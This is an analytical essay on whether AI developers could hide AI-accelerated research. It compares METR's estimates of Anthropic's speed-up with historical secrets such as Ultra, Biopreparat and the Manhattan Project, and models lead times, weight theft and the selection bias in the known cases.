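Later estimates fall just short of showing that AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace. In September, the company's documentation for its model Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for October and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 percent of the extra pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

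### A company can use a faster pace in private

The codebreaking comparison that Stix and colleagues quote is misleading about the risk of exposure. Every use of Ultra or the proximity fuze risked revealing something about it to the enemy. An AI company whose research speeds up can use the results directly in its next experiment, where no outsider will notice. In the formula for deciding when to use a decrypt, the added risk of exposure from each use would be close to zero, so the company would have almost no reason to hold back.

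Differential cryptanalysis is a better guide to secret AI acceleration. IBM and the NSA could benefit from it for years without revealing it, just as a company can benefit from a secret process inside its factory.

The Allied experience with cover stories is still relevant, because the company will eventually want to sell something, and people will ask why it is so good. There are plenty of ordinary explanations. Rodriguez mentions a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough, any of which could have started Anthropic's acceleration, though METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. A company that wanted to mislead people could credit its new staff and data, which would be real, as Biopreparat's medicines were.

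Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Rivals could watch its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. This argument is good for a new project as large as the Manhattan Project, but much weaker for a company that already runs huge data centers and finds a way to get more research out of them.

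### What could a few months of secrecy gain?

Britain hid Ultra for almost thirty years after the war, and Biopreparat operated for about fifteen years before its first major defector. The hidden periods in AI have been far shorter, at least where outsiders know the dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose results METR saw. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR published its assessment on 5 November, so the public heard about the models between a few weeks and four months after their training ended.

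A few months can still matter. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rival, counted in months of progress at the normal pace. It secretly doubles its pace for six months, while the rival carries on as before. The developer makes twelve months of progress and the rival makes six, so the developer ends up ten months ahead. With a starting lead of L months and a pace s times the normal one for t months, the final lead is

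L + (s − 1) × t

Over METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, the lead after six months would be:

| Developer's pace | Rival's pace never changes | Rival finds the same speed-up after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times normal | 5.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 times normal | 10 months | 7 months |
| 3 times normal | 16 months | 10 months |

How long the lead lasts depends on how fast the rival works after the secret period. A rival working at the normal pace would need ten months to reach the point where the developer was when that period ended, but one that had also doubled its pace would need only five. The developer therefore has a strong reason to hide its methods even after admitting to the speed-up, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

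The longest historical secrets exaggerate the risk that a six-month secret would leak. Under Grimes's formula, a secret kept by 1,000 people for six months has a 0.2 percent chance of coming out at his lowest leak rate and a 10 percent chance at the rate he found for the FBI. Secrecy would also do less harm in that time. Kantrowitz thought that secret projects decay over years, and Gross found that secrecy orders hurt later inventions mainly after three or four years.

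The proximity fuze and Window are more useful comparisons, because their value depended on how soon the enemy could respond. Window kept bomber losses low for about six weeks. American intelligence thought Germany would need at least six months to start making the fuze. An AI developer's secret would also be most valuable while its rivals were catching up, whether or not the secret came out later.

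### What does a thief get?

Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still took four years to test one. Part of the reason is that building a bomb required much more than science. Ord estimates that all the scientific work made up only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, so a government whose spies copied every scientific result would still have had to pay for almost everything else. He adds that the cost share understates how scarce good scientists were. Germany had the same problem when its troops captured the proximity fuze, because it lacked the factories to make it.

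Someone who steals model weights gets the product of the expensive stage. Katzke and Futerman warn that this could let a rival close the gap quickly and at very little cost. In the example above, a theft at the end of the six months would wipe out the ten-month lead. The thief would need a great many computers to run the model, but a competing AI company or a large state already has them.

The history of tacit knowledge suggests that someone who steals a model's weights might not know how to make the next model, because the weights do not include the training methods, the records of failed experiments or the staff's skill. But the thief could use the stolen model to help solve that problem, whereas a stolen bomb could not have helped with laboratory work. If the model sped up its owner's research, the thief has also stolen part of that speed-up.

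Protecting a project has drawbacks that Brodie would have recognized. Katzke and Futerman expect that cutting its computers off from outside networks and closely monitoring its staff would be expensive and might drive away the best researchers. Gathering the project in one place would also make it easier for an enemy to destroy.

### Customers, investors and close rivals

Anthropic needs to attract investors, unlike the Manhattan Project, which hid its spending in a war budget, or GCHQ and Biopreparat. KSL reported in November that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever.

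An AI company also needs customers, because revenue pays for more computing power, as Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. At that pace, if a company kept its best work off sale for a year, a competitor could end up able to buy far more computers. Government secrets therefore make long concealment look easier than it would be for a company. The industrial cases are more realistic, because an AI company can sell a model's answers without revealing how it made the model, much as the Chamberlens charged for deliveries without ever showing their forceps.

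Rivals are also closer to each other than they were in most of the historical cases. Cocks's encryption method stayed secret for about three and a half years, at a time when few outsiders were working on the problem. Several AI companies now have similar computers, read the same published research and hire from the same pool, so when one finds a method, another may soon find it too.

The nuclear powers show how much a rival's starting position matters. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States did, and a fusion bomb one year after, or three years after if one counts only its first true fusion bomb, in 1955. France, which started from much further back, tested its first fission bomb fifteen years after the United States and its first fusion bomb sixteen years after.

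The lag between the best closed models and open models, whose weights anyone can download, is only a rough guide to how fast rivals catch up in AI. It covers only released models, so it misses any lead that companies are hiding. Developers of open models can also study a closed model once it is on sale and train their own on its answers, which they cannot do with one that stays inside the company. Both problems make the lag look shorter than it would be for a hidden model, but the leader's closest competitor is often another closed company, which may need less time to catch up than the open developers. The lag is also measured in test scores, which a developer can raise by preparing for the tests.

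### Is the atomic bomb a useful comparison?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the danger and the military importance of both technologies. They also repeatedly note the same differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes very quickly, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. One group wants to control computer chips much as governments control uranium, but accepts that chips are harder to detect and that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

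Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that many of its uses do not require a close resemblance. People can use it to find concepts such as deterrence, avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. After World War II, for example, governments seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. She even counts learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a useful lesson. That standard is reasonable for someone looking for ideas, but it makes it hard to see what would count against the analogy. The differences matter more for predicting how long a secret will last.

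The borrowed concepts can also fail when progress is hidden. Hatz describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure to deter one another from seizing a dominant lead. A state can make that threat at the right moment only if it knows how far its rival has got. Katzke and Futerman see a further dilemma for a leading state, whose rivals may keep up if they can spy on its project and may attack it if they can't.

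Martin and Halina reject the Manhattan Project comparison outright in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that the bomb's builders started from well-understood physics, had a clearly defined problem, gathered most of the best experts in one place, received almost unlimited money from a state at war, and feared that Hitler would build a bomb first. Writing around 2019, Martin and Halina found none of these conditions in AI.

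Two of their objections look weaker now. They thought only a wealthy state, probably in wartime, could concentrate so much money on one project, but investors now supply enormous sums to single AI companies. AI has also improved very quickly without the theory of intelligence they thought was missing.

Their point about a clear goal has held up much better. The first test explosion, in July 1945, showed that the bomb project had succeeded. AI research has no such test, and METR says that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. A company could therefore hide a speed-up without knowing how large it is.

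Martin and Halina accept one parallel, that the scientists who built the bomb had little say in how the government used it. They prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later regulated. The grid may well be a better guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but nobody concealed it, so it doesn't help us understand secret AI development.

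Ord takes a middle position. He lists many of the differences himself and offers the history of the bomb as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs between two months and two years after each breakthrough. That range is too wide to settle the lead-time example, since a method that leaked after two months would give the developer little protection, while one that leaked after two years would protect it throughout. Ord uses the range to argue, more modestly, that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals might be too close behind to leave time for it. He also concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, with help from sympathizers that other countries might not have.

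Several of the works in Hatz's review discuss secrecy, but they differ in emphasis. Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. These two works and Ord's all study the same technology in the same decade, so even if they agreed, they would not be three independent pieces of evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about relying on a single case and about biases in the historical record.

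### The secrets that historians never see

Even with codebreaking, stealth aircraft and trade secrets added to the atomic bomb, the historical cases are not a fair sample of all secrets. Historians cannot study secrets that never came out, and they tend to overlook those that leaked almost immediately, because those never became important.

Suppose that out of 100 concealed advances, 60 leak within a month, 30 come out after ten years and 10 are still hidden after fifty. A historian who looks for famous cases will probably find only the 30 and conclude that such secrets last about ten years. That estimate is far too long for the 60 that leaked and far too short for the 10 still hidden, so just raising or lowering it won't correct it.

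The known cases are good evidence of what is possible. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept quiet for decades, and the Soviet Union hid a weapons program behind a real drug industry. But we can't infer from either case how often such attempts succeed. The reasons secrets came out are a little more useful than the dates they came out, since a defector with documents or a rival working on the same problem could expose an AI company too.

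The record for AI has its own selection problem. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration because Anthropic invited it in, and a company hiding a larger acceleration would have had good reason to refuse. The gaps of a few weeks to four months therefore come from a company that chose to be fairly open, and they could be much longer at one that wanted secrecy. If every leading company listed when it finished each model and when the public first heard of it, much of this bias would be removed. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could compile those dates for the two companies and publish them after a delay without revealing any research methods.
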